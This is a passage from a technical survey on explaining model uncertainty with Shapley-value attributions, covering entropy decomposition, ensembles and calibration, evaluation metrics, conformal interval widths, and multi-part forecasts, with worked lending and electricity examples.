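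Explanations that depend on the true label can also leak it. Jethani and colleagues prove that for some attribution methods of this kind, the top-ranked features predict the label better than the complete input does. Suppose we show only the feature that lowered the loss in each of the two cases above. We show B when Y = 1, which gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.75, and A when Y = 0, which gives it a probability of 0.5. Showing both features gives 0.5 in both cases, so using the label to choose features has made the outcome look more predictable than it is. In a medical example from the same paper, a patient with a 55 per cent chance of readmission appears to have an 80 per cent chance when the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain". Scores that depend only on the features, such as SHAP-KL, cannot leak the true label on average.

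## Estimating entropy attributions from a trained model

The two-bit examples assumed that we know the true probabilities. With a trained model, we only have an estimate of how uncertain each case is. Watson and colleagues call this estimate h(x), and their procedure works with any h that takes a complete input:

1. Choose whether to explain the total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.
2. Build the estimator h.
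3. Choose the reference cases that supply values for unknown features, and choose marginal or conditional sampling.
4. Choose which subsets of features to evaluate.
5. For each subset, keep the case's own values for those features, fill in the rest many times, and average h over the results. Put these averages into the Shapley formula.
6. Check that the scores add up to h(x) minus the average of h over the reference cases.

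Step 5 computes the averaged entropy, as Watson and colleagues do in all their experiments, because the conditional entropy would require the outcome distribution for every subset of features. They mention training a new estimator for each subset but consider this impractical for large datasets or complex models.

The choice in step 1 can change the explanation completely. Suppose a lender has an ensemble of two models. Low incomes and missed payments are independent, and each affects half of all applicants. Both models predict a default probability of 0.1 for applicants with neither and 0.5 for those with only a low income. For anyone with a missed payment, one model predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9. An applicant with both features gets these scores, in bits:

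| Uncertainty explained | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| Epistemic | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The two features look equally important in the total score, but only the missed payment makes the models disagree. Shapley values are linear, so the aleatoric and epistemic scores should add up to the total score if all three calculations use the same subsets and reference cases. This provides a second check.

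### Building the estimator and sampling the subsets

For a classifier, h can be the entropy of the predicted probabilities, known as the plug-in estimate. To split it, we also need an ensemble, such as repeated runs of one neural network with randomly chosen units switched off in each run (Monte Carlo dropout). Watson and colleagues used 50 such runs for a classifier of handwritten digits.

For a numerical outcome, they fit one model to predict the mean and a second to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared residuals. If the outcome is normally distributed with variance σ², its entropy in nats is ½ ln σ² plus a constant, so dividing each of the second model's Shapley values by two gives an entropy score. The logarithm of a squared normal error is on average 1.27 lower than ln σ², but this constant cancels because Shapley values are computed from differences between predictions.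 The residuals should come from cases the first model was not trained on, because a flexible model partly fits the noise in its training data, which makes its residuals there too small.

With 40 features, the Shapley formula for one feature involves about 550 billion subsets of the others. Each subset size has the same total weight, but there are far fewer very small and very large subsets than medium-sized ones. As Watson and colleagues point out, the subsets with at most 9 or at least 30 features therefore have half the weight but make up about 0.1 per cent of all subsets. Evaluating all 586 million of them is still impractical, so we draw a size at random and then a random subset of that size. Pairing each subset with its complement reduces the sampling error.

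Checking the sum in step 6 catches coding mistakes, such as explaining the log variance but comparing the scores with the variance. It can't show that h is accurate or that we have sampled enough subsets. KernelSHAP always passes this check because its regression forces the scores to have the right sum.

### Experiments with known sources of uncertainty

Watson and colleagues compared samplers on simulated data with four correlated, normally distributed features and a normal outcome whose mean and variance both depended on the features. This let them calculate the true entropy scores. They evaluated every subset of features and filled in the unknown ones with KernelSHAP and four other methods. No method was best throughout, and most approached the true scores as the sample grew. When the features were correlated, samplers that model the dependence tended to have smaller errors than those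 that ignore it. The true scores are evidently conditional, so marginal scores count as errors here even when they are correct estimates of the marginal quantity.

They then tested whether the scores can show which feature has changed in the data. They trained boosted trees on four public datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals from the ionosphere, and sonar) and added a little noise to one randomly chosen feature in each test set. The altered feature received large positive or negative entropy scores, although its values rarely left the range of the training data. But they altered only one feature per dataset and judged the result from plots. They also didn't compare the entropy scores with ordinary SHAP scores, which might also have revealed the altered feature.

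A modified version of the Friedman benchmark, a standard test for regression methods, gives clearer evidence. Five of its ten independent features determine the mean of the outcome, and the other five determine its variance. With 2,000 training cases, the scores for the mean and for the variance each clustered around zero for the five features that do not determine that quantity. For example, 90 per cent of the variance model's scores lay between −0.48 and 1.03 for one variance feature, and between −0.05 and 0.13 for the corresponding mean feature.

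In real data, the same features may drive both a prediction and its uncertainty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) examines a network that predicts a correction to gyroscope readings and the log variance of that correction. Readings from the gyroscope's y-axis dominated the attributions for both outputs. When this happens, the variance attributions add little to the ordinary ones.

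Watson and colleagues also repeated the Friedman experiment with 5,000 training cases and deleted up to half of the feature values at random. They ranked the features by the absolute value of their variance scores and measured how well this ranking separated the five variance features from the rest. With half the values missing, the AUC was 0.682, meaning that a variance feature outranked an irrelevant one in about 17 of 25 comparisons, where chance would give 12.5. This tests whether the method finds the features that drive the variance. It doesn't test which missing value would reduce the uncertainty most, although they present it as a test of choosing which missing values to collect.

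### How the estimates go wrong

Miscalibration directly affects entropy scores. Recalibrating with a temperature of 2 lowers an overconfident prediction of 0.9 to 0.75, which raises its entropy from 0.469 to 0.811 bits. The same temperature lowers a prediction of 0.6 to 0.55, which raises its entropy only from 0.971 to 0.993 bits. The difference in entropy between the two predictions, which their attributions have to explain, therefore shrinks from 0.50 to 0.18 bits.

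Users should therefore recalibrate the model before they attribute its entropy. ReCalX, which fits a separate temperature for each proportion of features replaced, is less suitable here because it adjusts each prediction to the information in the remaining features, which moves the averaged entropy towards the conditional entropy.

Errors in a regression model's mean predictions can look like noise. Suppose losses have a variance of 1 for all borrowers, but the model's mean predictions are 2 too low for the self-employed. Their average squared residual is then 1 + 2² = 5, and self-employment wrongly appears as a source of unpredictability in the variance scores. Plotting average residuals against each feature can reveal this.

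Marginal sampling is especially problematic for epistemic scores because ensembles tend to disagree most about inputs unlike their training data. For the three models with x₁ = x₂, the epistemic uncertainty is zero on every real input and 0.32 bits on mixed inputs. Learning either feature first therefore appears to add 0.16 bits, and then learning the other appears to remove them. These contributions cancel here because the features are symmetric, but they need not cancel in general.

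An ensemble can also have too much or too little disagreement. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that its size depends on settings that people usually choose for other reasons, such as the learning rate or whether each member trains on all the data. Too much regularisation, for example, usually makes an ensemble overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. A single temperature cannot raise one and lower the other, so they fit two constants, c₁ and c₂, on held-out cases. If f_m is member m's logit and f̄ is the average logit, the adjusted logit is

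f̄ / c₁ + (c₂ / c₁)(f_m − f̄)

Here c₁ acts as an ordinary temperature, and c₂ widens or narrows the disagreement. Setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5 turns predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. The total entropy stays at 1 bit, but the epistemic part falls from 0.531 to 0.189 bits. Heiss and colleagues report that their method reduced log loss by up to 15 per cent on text classification. This is only indirect evidence that the split improved, because log loss depends only on the averaged prediction, which in this example is 0.5 both before and after rescaling.

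Most ensembles of neural networks vary only the training seed. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also trained ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data to separate the effects of seed and data. On three image datasets and one of news articles, the epistemic uncertainty due to the data was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times that due to the seed. An ordinary ensemble's estimate was close to the uncertainty due to the seed but missed that due to the data, so by their figures it captured roughly 54 to 78 per cent of the total epistemic uncertainty. Its epistemic scores for features therefore mostly show which features make predictions depend on the seed. Jain and Bates suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce epistemic uncertainty more than collecting data would.

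Small ensembles also miss some of the disagreement between members. If the members differ only slightly, an ensemble of M members captures on average about (M − 1)/M of the epistemic uncertainty that a very large ensemble would capture, so an ensemble of five misses about a fifth.

Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation depends on the use. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive when they used total uncertainty to choose which predictions to reject. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed it at recognising images very unlike the training data, a common test of epistemic uncertainty. Evidential networks, which try to estimate both kinds of uncertainty with one model, were among the worst at both tasks.

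### The dispute over splitting entropy

Even with a well-built ensemble, the entropy formulas may not measure the right things. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. Wimmer and colleagues found that this measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent in several ways, and they also questioned whether the two parts should add up to a total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists three of their objections: mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, it need not increase when the members spread out around the same average, and it changes when all predictions shift by the same amount.

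If complete ignorance means that every default probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. It is a full bit if half the members give default a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0. The second value is higher because mutual information measures how much uncertainty we expect to lose by learning the right model. Learning which half is right would settle the outcome, whereas learning the default probability under complete ignorance would usually leave some doubt.

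The claim about spreading out is wrong as stated. If the members' predictions move apart without changing their average, the total entropy stays the same. The members' average entropy falls because entropy is concave, so the mutual information rises.

The effect of a shift is real. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.029 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while 0.05 and 0.25 give 0.061 bits. Jain and Bates show that for a yes-or-no outcome and a large training set, the mutual information in nats is approximately

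Var(p) / ( 2p(1 − p) )

where Var(p) is the variance of the predicted probability. They consider this sensible, because if the outcome is nearly certain but the predictions vary, we can expect to reduce our uncertainty.

The objection to adding up the two parts matters more for attribution. A yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of entropy, so when the average prediction is 0.5, a rise in one part forces a fall in the other. In the two-model example, the missed payment has an aleatoric score of −0.20, although we have no evidence that borrowers with missed payments are more predictable. The score is negative because the two models make confident predictions in opposite directions. If the true probability for these borrowers is 0.5, a missed payment raises the aleatoric uncertainty.

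Most defences of the split are practical. Watson and colleagues keep it because it is widely used, and they let users substitute another measure. Jain and Bates acknowledge its drawbacks but cite its conceptual foundation and practical success. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as standard for choosing which cases to label, rejecting uncertain predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs. None of this answers the objection to adding up the parts, and the practical record is mixed. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty perform close to chance when aleatoric uncertainty is substantial.

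One alternative is to split the variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with average prediction p̄, the formula is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

where the last term is the epistemic part. It equals 0.01 both for predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 and for predictions of 0.05 and 0.25, so a shift no longer matters. But the two parts still share a limited total, at most 0.25, so one can still rise at the other's expense. For numerical outcomes, *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that variance captures only part of the disagreement. Two members that predict the same mean but different spreads have no epistemic variance at all, while their mutual information is positive.

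Anyone who needs epistemic scores can compute them with both splits and be cautious about any feature that ranks high under only one. Explaining the total entropy avoids the problem.

### Testing uncertainty attributions

For a real prediction, we don't know how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight metrics to neural networks trained on wine-quality data and on handwritten digits. Feature flipping replaces the highest-scoring features first and tracks the remaining uncertainty. Repeatability compares the scores from different random seeds, and input stability measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Complexity measures how evenly the scores are spread across the features.

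The remaining metrics test what Schiller and colleagues call conveyance, meaning whether added uncertainty shows up in the scores of the right features. For rank improvement, they move one feature four standard deviations above its mean and calculate

(old rank − new rank) / old rank

A feature that rises from fourth place to first gets 0.75. Conveyance similarity instead compares the scores with a linear approximation of how dropout should change them. The table gives the results for the wine data with dropout. LRP, integrated gradients (IG) and input × gradient (I×G) work backwards through the network.

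| Metric | Better | LRP | IG | I×G | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Input stability | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity | Lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
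| Rank improvement | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Schiller and colleagues tested SHAP with a procedure from Bley and colleagues, so its poor results aren't evidence against the procedure of Watson and colleagues. The Bley procedure explains each member's prediction separately and uses the variance of a feature's scores across members as that feature's uncertainty score. Sampling noise in SHAP or LIME adds to that variance, so Schiller and colleagues expected both methods to do badly and included them to test whether the metrics would reflect this. With 11 features, evaluating all 2,048 subsets would have removed the noise from sampling subsets.

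Bley and colleagues' procedure also comes close to measuring explanation instability instead of predictive uncertainty. For the three models with x₁ = x₂, each feature's logit score has a variance of 2/3, yet the predictions have no variance. The negative covariance between the two scores cancels these variances, but the procedure leaves it out.

If the new ranks were random, the average rank improvement for 11 features would be −0.65, because a fall from first place to last counts as −10 and no rise can count for more than 0.91. SHAP's −0.498 is therefore close to chance, while LIME's −2.012 means the altered features systematically lost rank. The negative rank improvement of every method on the digits doesn't by itself show that the scores moved in the wrong direction.

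SHAP also had the best input stability on the wine data, even though the order of its scores was almost unrelated from one seed to the next. Rank improvement and conveyance similarity are supposed to measure the same property, but they were almost uncorrelated.

Schiller and colleagues also found that dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of units, beat dropout on most metrics. But they applied dropconnect only to the last layer, where a linear approximation is nearly exact, which largely explains its high conveyance similarity.

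In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) train a network to reconstruct each patient's features, then multiply each feature's reconstruction error by the feature's importance to the prediction. For one wrong prediction of lung cancer, "smoker" contributed most to the uncertainty score, and an oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much the patient smoked. In a study with medical experts, such explanations raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone. The score measures how unusual a case is rather than its entropy, and on the colorectal cancer data, entropy correlated more strongly with the model's errors (0.703 against 0.602).

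### Comparing learned scores with exact ones

In small games, researchers can compute the exact scores. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, trained agents to play tic-tac-toe and a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper, and explained the variance of the game's result G. If the agent sees only the cells in C, this variance splits into

Var(G | o_C) = Var( Q(O) | o_C ) + E[ Var(G | O) | o_C ]

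where o_C is the visible part of the board, O is the full board and Q(O) is the expected result given the full board, all for a fixed move. The first term comes from the hidden cells, and the second is the randomness that remains when the agent sees everything, such as an unpredictable opponent. The second term is the variance counterpart of the averaged entropy, and the sum of the two corresponds to the conditional entropy.

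EXPOSURE uses one network both to play and to explain. The network accepts boards with any cells hidden, forms a belief about what those cells contain, and predicts the mean and variance of the result. Farhadyar and colleagues compared it with a similar agent without this belief and with a separate network trained to imitate an ordinary agent on partly hidden boards. The table gives the average rank correlation with the exact Shapley values in tic-tac-toe.

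| Opponent | Uncertainty explained | EXPOSURE | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Hidden cells | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Random | Remaining randomness | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Near-perfect | Hidden cells | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Near-perfect | Remaining randomness | 0.85 | 0.65 |

EXPOSURE was the most accurate in both games, but a correlation of 0.42 is modest for a nine-cell board. Against both opponents, the scores for hidden cells were less accurate than those for the remaining randomness. The hidden-cell scores depend on how the unknown features vary given the known ones.

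The "exact" values use each agent's own predictions for the full board, so the comparison tests how well the networks handle hidden cells. An agent with a badly wrong variance estimate could still do well. Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge that agreement in rank doesn't establish calibration and that their split leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

### Applications to language models

Explaining a language model's uncertainty requires first deciding what counts as its prediction and what counts as a feature. Sarpong and Commey note that the prediction could be a single token, a whole response or the correctness of an answer, and the features could be anything from parts of words to retrieved documents.

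Watson and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by using BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The outcome then has two values, and the features are the words. In one uncertain review, the entropy scores highlighted the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". Watson and colleagues show only two reviews and judge the explanations by eye.

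*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) addresses free-form answers to ambiguous prompts. The method finds the ambiguous phrases, generates possible clarifications for each, and groups the model's responses by meaning before computing their entropy. The worth of a set of phrases is the average entropy that remains after we clarify them. Suppose a user asks for the distance from Paris to Cambridge, where Paris could be in France or Texas and Cambridge in England or Massachusetts. If all four readings are equally likely and give different answers, the entropy is 2 bits, and clarifying either name removes 1 bit.

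In theory, clarifying a phrase cannot raise the entropy, because the method averages over possible clarifications. But if each set of phrases is estimated separately, estimation error can produce a rise. The method prevents this by averaging the answer distributions of a prompt's more specific versions to get the distribution for the less specific one.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score tokens by a log ratio of probabilities and read these scores alongside the entropy of the response. They don't divide the entropy itself among the input tokens. Their evaluation covers eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show how reliably the scores identify unstable parts of a response.

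## Attributing interval width and the uncertainty of outputs with several parts

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one borrower will leave either nothing or $1,000 unpaid, with equal probability, and another will leave either nothing or $10,000, also with equal probability. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, although the second loss is much harder to budget for. A lender who sets money aside for losses works with a range of amounts and may want to know which features make that range wide. Entropy can also be too limited when a forecast has several parts. An electricity company planning a day's supply forecasts 24 hourly values, and the entropy of each hour's prediction doesn't show whether the errors tend to occur together.

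### Interval width as the value function

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, define the worth of a feature subset as the width of the conformal interval that we get from those features alone. They use three kinds of split conformal prediction:

| Method | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | f(x) ± q | 2q |
| Scaled errors | f(x) ± q σ(x) | 2q σ(x) |
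| Quantile regression | from l(x) − q to u(x) + q | u(x) − l(x) + 2q |

Here f(x) is the predicted outcome, σ(x) is a second model's estimate of the typical error for case x, and l(x) and u(x) are predicted lower and upper quantiles. Each method sets q by ranking scores on a calibration set of held-out cases. The score is the absolute error in the basic method, that error divided by σ(x) in the second, and the distance by which the outcome falls outside the predicted quantiles in the third.

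The exact calculation repeats the whole conformal procedure for every subset S:

1. Train a model on the training cases, using only the features in S.
2. Compute this model's scores on the calibration set and take the ranked value q_S.
3. Build the interval for the new case and record its width.

With d features, this means training 2^d models, or 4,096 for 12 features. Averaging the full model's interval width over the unknown features, as the averaged-entropy game does, would take less computation, but every feature would score zero because the basic method gives every case the same width. Retraining also gives each subset an interval with the stated marginal coverage for someone who knows only those features.

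The retrained widths resemble the conditional entropy because they measure how uncertain we are when we know only S. They describe what the training procedure can do with each set of features, not how the deployed model uses them. If two features always have equal values and the deployed model uses only one of them, the other still gets a share, because a model trained on it alone would predict equally well.

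Suppose the lender's interval for an unpaid amount is $10,000 wide with no features, $9,000 with income, $6,000 with the payment record and $3,000 with both. Income narrows the interval by $1,000 when it is added first and by $3,000 when it is added second, so its score, the average change, is −$2,000. The payment record's score is −$5,000. The two scores add up to −$7,000, the total change in width. Scores can also be positive, because adding features to a model can increase its errors on the calibration set.

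Sometimes only one end of the interval matters. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the example of flood risk, where the upper limit for the river level matters most, and they also use the endpoints as value functions. For the basic and scaled methods, the upper endpoint is the prediction plus half the width. Shapley values are linear, so

score for the upper endpoint = score for the prediction + ½ × score for the width

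as long as all three use the same retrained models. A feature that raises the predicted loss by $500 and narrows the interval by $1,000 has no net effect on the upper endpoint. A lender who holds reserves against that endpoint would see a score of zero, even though the feature affects both the prediction and its uncertainty.

### Proportional Shapley values

In the example, income and the payment record narrow the interval by $1,000 and $4,000 separately but by $7,000 together. The Shapley value splits the extra $2,000 equally. Il Idrissi and colleagues also compute proportional Shapley values, which split it according to the worth of each feature alone. In general, the extra value that arises from combining the features in a set A is its Harsanyi dividend,

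Δ(A) = Σ_{B ⊆ A} (−1)^{|A|−|B|} v(B)

and feature j receives the share |v({j})| / Σ_{k ∈ A} |v({k})| of it.

The paper describes this as dividing the credit in proportion to each feature's contribution. Applied to raw widths, though, the formula gives more credit to the less informative feature, because that feature leaves a wider interval. Income alone leaves a width of $9,000 and the payment record alone leaves $6,000, so income gets 60 per cent of the extra narrowing. The paper also gives a normalised value function, which first subtracts the width with no features. Income's share is then 20 per cent, in line with the $1,000 and $4,000 by which income and the payment record each narrow the interval on their own.

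| Rule | Income | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | −$2,000 | −$5,000 |
| Proportional, raw widths | −$2,200 | −$4,800 |
| Proportional, normalised widths | −$1,400 | −$5,600 |

Anyone who uses proportional values for widths should normalise first. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest that users can be more confident in a ranking if both rules produce it. But the rules use the same trained models and calibration set, so an error in the widths would affect both. Agreement shows only that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two rules we use to divide the dividends.

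### What the width experiments show

To reduce computation, Il Idrissi and colleagues sample m random orders of the d features and train only the models that these orders require, at most m × d. On simulated data with 16 features, using 1,000 orders was about ten times faster than training all 65,536 models. They also applied the method to blog data with 238 features, using 50 orders and 11,841 models. Each feature's score in that analysis is an average of only 50 contributions, so its sampling error is about a seventh of the standard deviation of those contributions.

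They prove that, for fixed widths, the sampled scores are unbiased and converge to the exact ones. The proof doesn't cover changes in width caused by a new training seed or calibration set, which can matter. One of their datasets has 1,030 concrete samples, which leaves about 165 for calibration. If the errors are normally distributed, the width of a 90 per cent interval from 165 cases has a standard error of about 7 per cent of that width. Part of this error cancels when we subtract one subset's width from another's, because all subsets use the same calibration cases.

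Il Idrissi and colleagues used Watson and colleagues' modified version of the Friedman benchmark, with an irrelevant eleventh feature added, to test whether interval widths add anything to the usual measures. The width scores for the scaled and quantile methods fell between the mean and variance scores. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that widths capture something beyond the mean and variance.

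The benchmark doesn't support this well, because its outcome is normally distributed, so the mean and variance determine the ideal interval. Retraining is a more likely explanation. When the model is retrained without a feature that shifts the mean, it makes larger errors and the interval gets wider, so the feature gets credit for narrowing it. Such features get credit under conditional entropy for the same reason.

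Real data has no true scores to compare with. For the concrete samples, the features ranked differently by their effect on interval width than by their effect on predicted strength. For the Facebook posts, the ranking for the upper endpoint depended on whether the quantile model was linear or a random forest, and on which rule split the dividends.

### How the calibration set affects one applicant's width

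The width of an applicant's interval also depends on other borrowers. With scaled errors, the applicant's file determines σ(x) and the calibration set determines q. If σ(x) is $800 and q is 2.5, the interval is $4,000 wide. If the lender recalibrates on borrowers for whom σ tends to underestimate the error, q may rise to 3 and the width to $4,800, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. An explanation that divides the whole $4,800 among the applicant's features leaves out the effect of the calibration set.

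*A Tale of Two Uncertainties*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses the problem by splitting the width into a global and a local part. Global attributions explain the baseline uncertainty that comes from calibration, and local attributions explain how far an individual case departs from it. The two sets of scores still add up to the total width. The paper reports that the split can change decisions substantially, though its experiments use only synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

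A simple version of the idea uses the average width over all cases as the baseline. If the average σ is $600, the applicant's $4,000 width consists of a $3,000 baseline and a $1,000 local excess. When q rises to 3, the baseline becomes $3,600 and the local excess $1,200, so the excess still depends on the calibration set, but the ratio of the applicant's width to the average stays at 1.33. With quantile regression, q adds the same amount to every width, so the local excess doesn't change. In the basic method, every case has the same width, so the local excess is always zero.

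*ConformaDecompose* (2026) traces interval width to calibration cases instead of features. It gradually reduces the weight of cases unlike the one in question and records how the width changes. RC Trust's *when calibration makes uncertainty look larger* describes an application to used cars. For a fairly new, valuable car with low mileage, much older cars with high mileage had widened the interval. Reducing their weight narrowed it from about $4,855 to $4,545, a reduction of 6.4 per cent.

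*ConformaDecompose* calls the uncertainty that calibration adds epistemic. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this uncertainty can be reduced without changing the model, by choosing more comparable calibration cases. The narrower interval also needs a coverage check, because the argument behind the basic guarantee does not apply directly when the weights depend on the new case. That argument assumes that the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

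### Explaining the p-values of a conformal classifier

In classification, conformal prediction produces a set of classes instead of an interval. It gives each class a p-value, roughly the share of calibration cases that fit their true class no better than the new case fits the class in question. The prediction set contains every class whose p-value is above the tolerated error rate. *Explaining Set-Valued Predictions* (Johansson, Sönströd and Maalej, 2025) uses SHAP to attribute each class's p-value to the features.

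This gives information that ordinary scores for a yes-or-no prediction can't provide. The probabilities of default and repayment add up to 1, so a feature that raises one must lower the other by the same amount. The p-values have no fixed sum, so one feature can lower both. With an error rate of 0.1, p-values of 0.4 and 0.3 put both classes in the set, which makes the prediction ambiguous. P-values of 0.04 and 0.02 leave the set empty, and a feature may have lowered both. Johansson and colleagues propose using such explanations to detect ambiguous predictions and cases unlike the training data.

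How the classifier measures fit determines whether low p-values indicate an unusual case. A common measure is the predicted probability of the class. Suppose that for 97 per cent of calibration borrowers, the predicted probability of the actual outcome was above 0.6. An applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.5 then has p-values of about 0.03 or less for both classes. These p-values are low because the prediction is less certain than usual, and the applicant's file may still be ordinary.

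### Three entropy games for a forecast with several parts

When a forecast has several parts, explaining each part separately can miss how they vary together. Koenen and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Biccari and colleagues that any attribution that satisfies the standard Shapley axioms for an output with several components must treat each component separately. A feature that affects only the dependence between hours would then score zero. Koenen and colleagues get around this by using value functions that are single numbers but depend on the joint distribution. For a forecast Y = (Y_1, …, Y_T), they define three games:

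| Game | Entropy | What its scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | H(Y_t \| x) | The uncertainty of part t alone |
| Sequential | H(Y_t \| Y_1, …, Y_{t−1}, x) | The uncertainty of part t once we know the earlier parts |
| Joint | H(Y_1, …, Y_T \| x) | The uncertainty of the whole forecast |

All three average over the unknown features, like the averaged-entropy game for a single outcome. The joint entropy is the sum of the sequential entropies, by the chain rule. Since Shapley values are linear, a feature's joint score is also the sum of its sequential scores. The sequential scores show where in the forecast the feature's effect arises.

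The dependence between the parts is measured by the total correlation,

TC = Σ_t H(Y_t | x) − H(Y_1, …, Y_T | x)

which is zero when the parts are independent given x and positive otherwise. A feature's total-correlation score equals the sum of its marginal scores minus its joint score.

Consider a normally distributed forecast for two hours, in which each hour has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ. Each hour has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe), or 1.42 nats, whatever the correlation. The joint entropy is

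H(Y_1, Y_2) = ln(2πe) + ½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the joint entropy from 2.84 to 2.01 nats, a fall of 0.83.

Now suppose that feature B sets the correlation to 0 in half of all cases and 0.9 in the rest. An independent feature A sets the standard deviation of both hours to 1 in half of all cases and 3 in the rest. For a case with the higher correlation and the higher standard deviation, the scores in nats are:

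| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 2 given hour 1 | Joint | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0.42 |

B's joint score is half of 0.83 because the baseline is the average over all cases. Analyzing each hour alone would miss B completely. The sequential scores depend on the order of the parts. If we took hour 2 first, B's −0.42 would belong to hour 1 given hour 2, but its joint score would not change. Koenen and colleagues therefore limit the sequential game to outputs with a natural order, such as time.

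If the company has to buy enough electricity for both hours together, it needs the variance of the total, which is 2 + 2ρ when each hour has a variance of 1. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the joint entropy but increases the variance of the total from 2 to 3.8. A correlation of −0.9 gives the same joint entropy as 0.9 but reduces the variance of the total to 0.2. Joint entropy and total correlation don't show the sign of the correlation, so a planner who cares about totals should attribute the variance of the total instead.

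### NGBoost, DeepAR and Chronos-T5

How we compute the entropies depends on what the forecasting model provides. For a normally distributed forecast, all three games have exact formulas that use only the covariance matrix, so a feature that affects only the mean gets a score of zero. If the model instead predicts each value from the earlier ones, we sample possible histories and average the entropy of the next value over them, which gives the sequential entropies and then the joint ones. If the model produces only sample forecasts, we have to estimate the entropies from the samples.

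After trying the exact formulas on simulated data, Koenen and colleagues applied them to bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. They used NGBoost, a boosting method, to predict a full normal distribution from eight features. On one working day, low morning humidity reduced the uncertainty of nearly every block. The sequential scores for humidity were smaller, because the earlier blocks already contained part of its information. Across the test set, whether a day was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but not the joint uncertainty, while the opposite was true of the morning temperature and humidity.

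On one weekend day, the morning temperature lowered the joint entropy and strongly increased the dependence between blocks. More dependence itself lowers the joint entropy, so a feature can have a negative joint score even if it makes the individual blocks less predictable. We also need the marginal scores to see whether it does.

They then compared two models on electricity use, forecasting one day in twelve two-hour blocks. DeepAR is a recurrent neural network that they trained on these data. Chronos-T5 is a pretrained time-series model, which they used without further training. They grouped the inputs into three calendar features and three periods of past consumption, and evaluated all 64 subsets of these six groups for 100 forecasts per model. For each forecast they computed the cross-component share,

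Σ_j |φ_j^TC| / ( Σ_j |φ_j^joint| + Σ_j |φ_j^TC| )

where φ_j^TC and φ_j^joint are the total-correlation and joint scores of input group j. The share is 0.5 if the inputs change only the dependence between blocks, and 0 if they never change it.

Chronos-T5 had a much larger share than DeepAR, although their average errors were nearly the same (0.130 and 0.127, relative to each series' mean consumption). For DeepAR, two sample-based estimates of the entropies closely matched the values calculated from the model's own formulas. For Chronos-T5, the two estimates differed substantially, so the size of its share is uncertain. Koenen and colleagues still found a clear difference between the models whichever estimator they used.

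The share measures how much the inputs change the predicted dependence relative to the average case. This is narrower than what they call it, a diagnostic of how much joint structure a forecaster has learned. If a model correctly predicts a correlation of 0.9 in every case, its total-correlation scores and its share are all zero. A large share also doesn't show that the predicted dependence is right. The average error doesn't show this either, because it concerns only the point forecasts.

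Drawing more samples doesn't always improve the estimates. In a separate test, DeepAR predicted each value with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. An estimator that assumed normality became less accurate as the number of samples grew, because with few samples a bias in the opposite direction had offset the effect of the wrong assumption.

### Choosing between entropy, variance and width

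The choice should follow from what the user does with the forecast.

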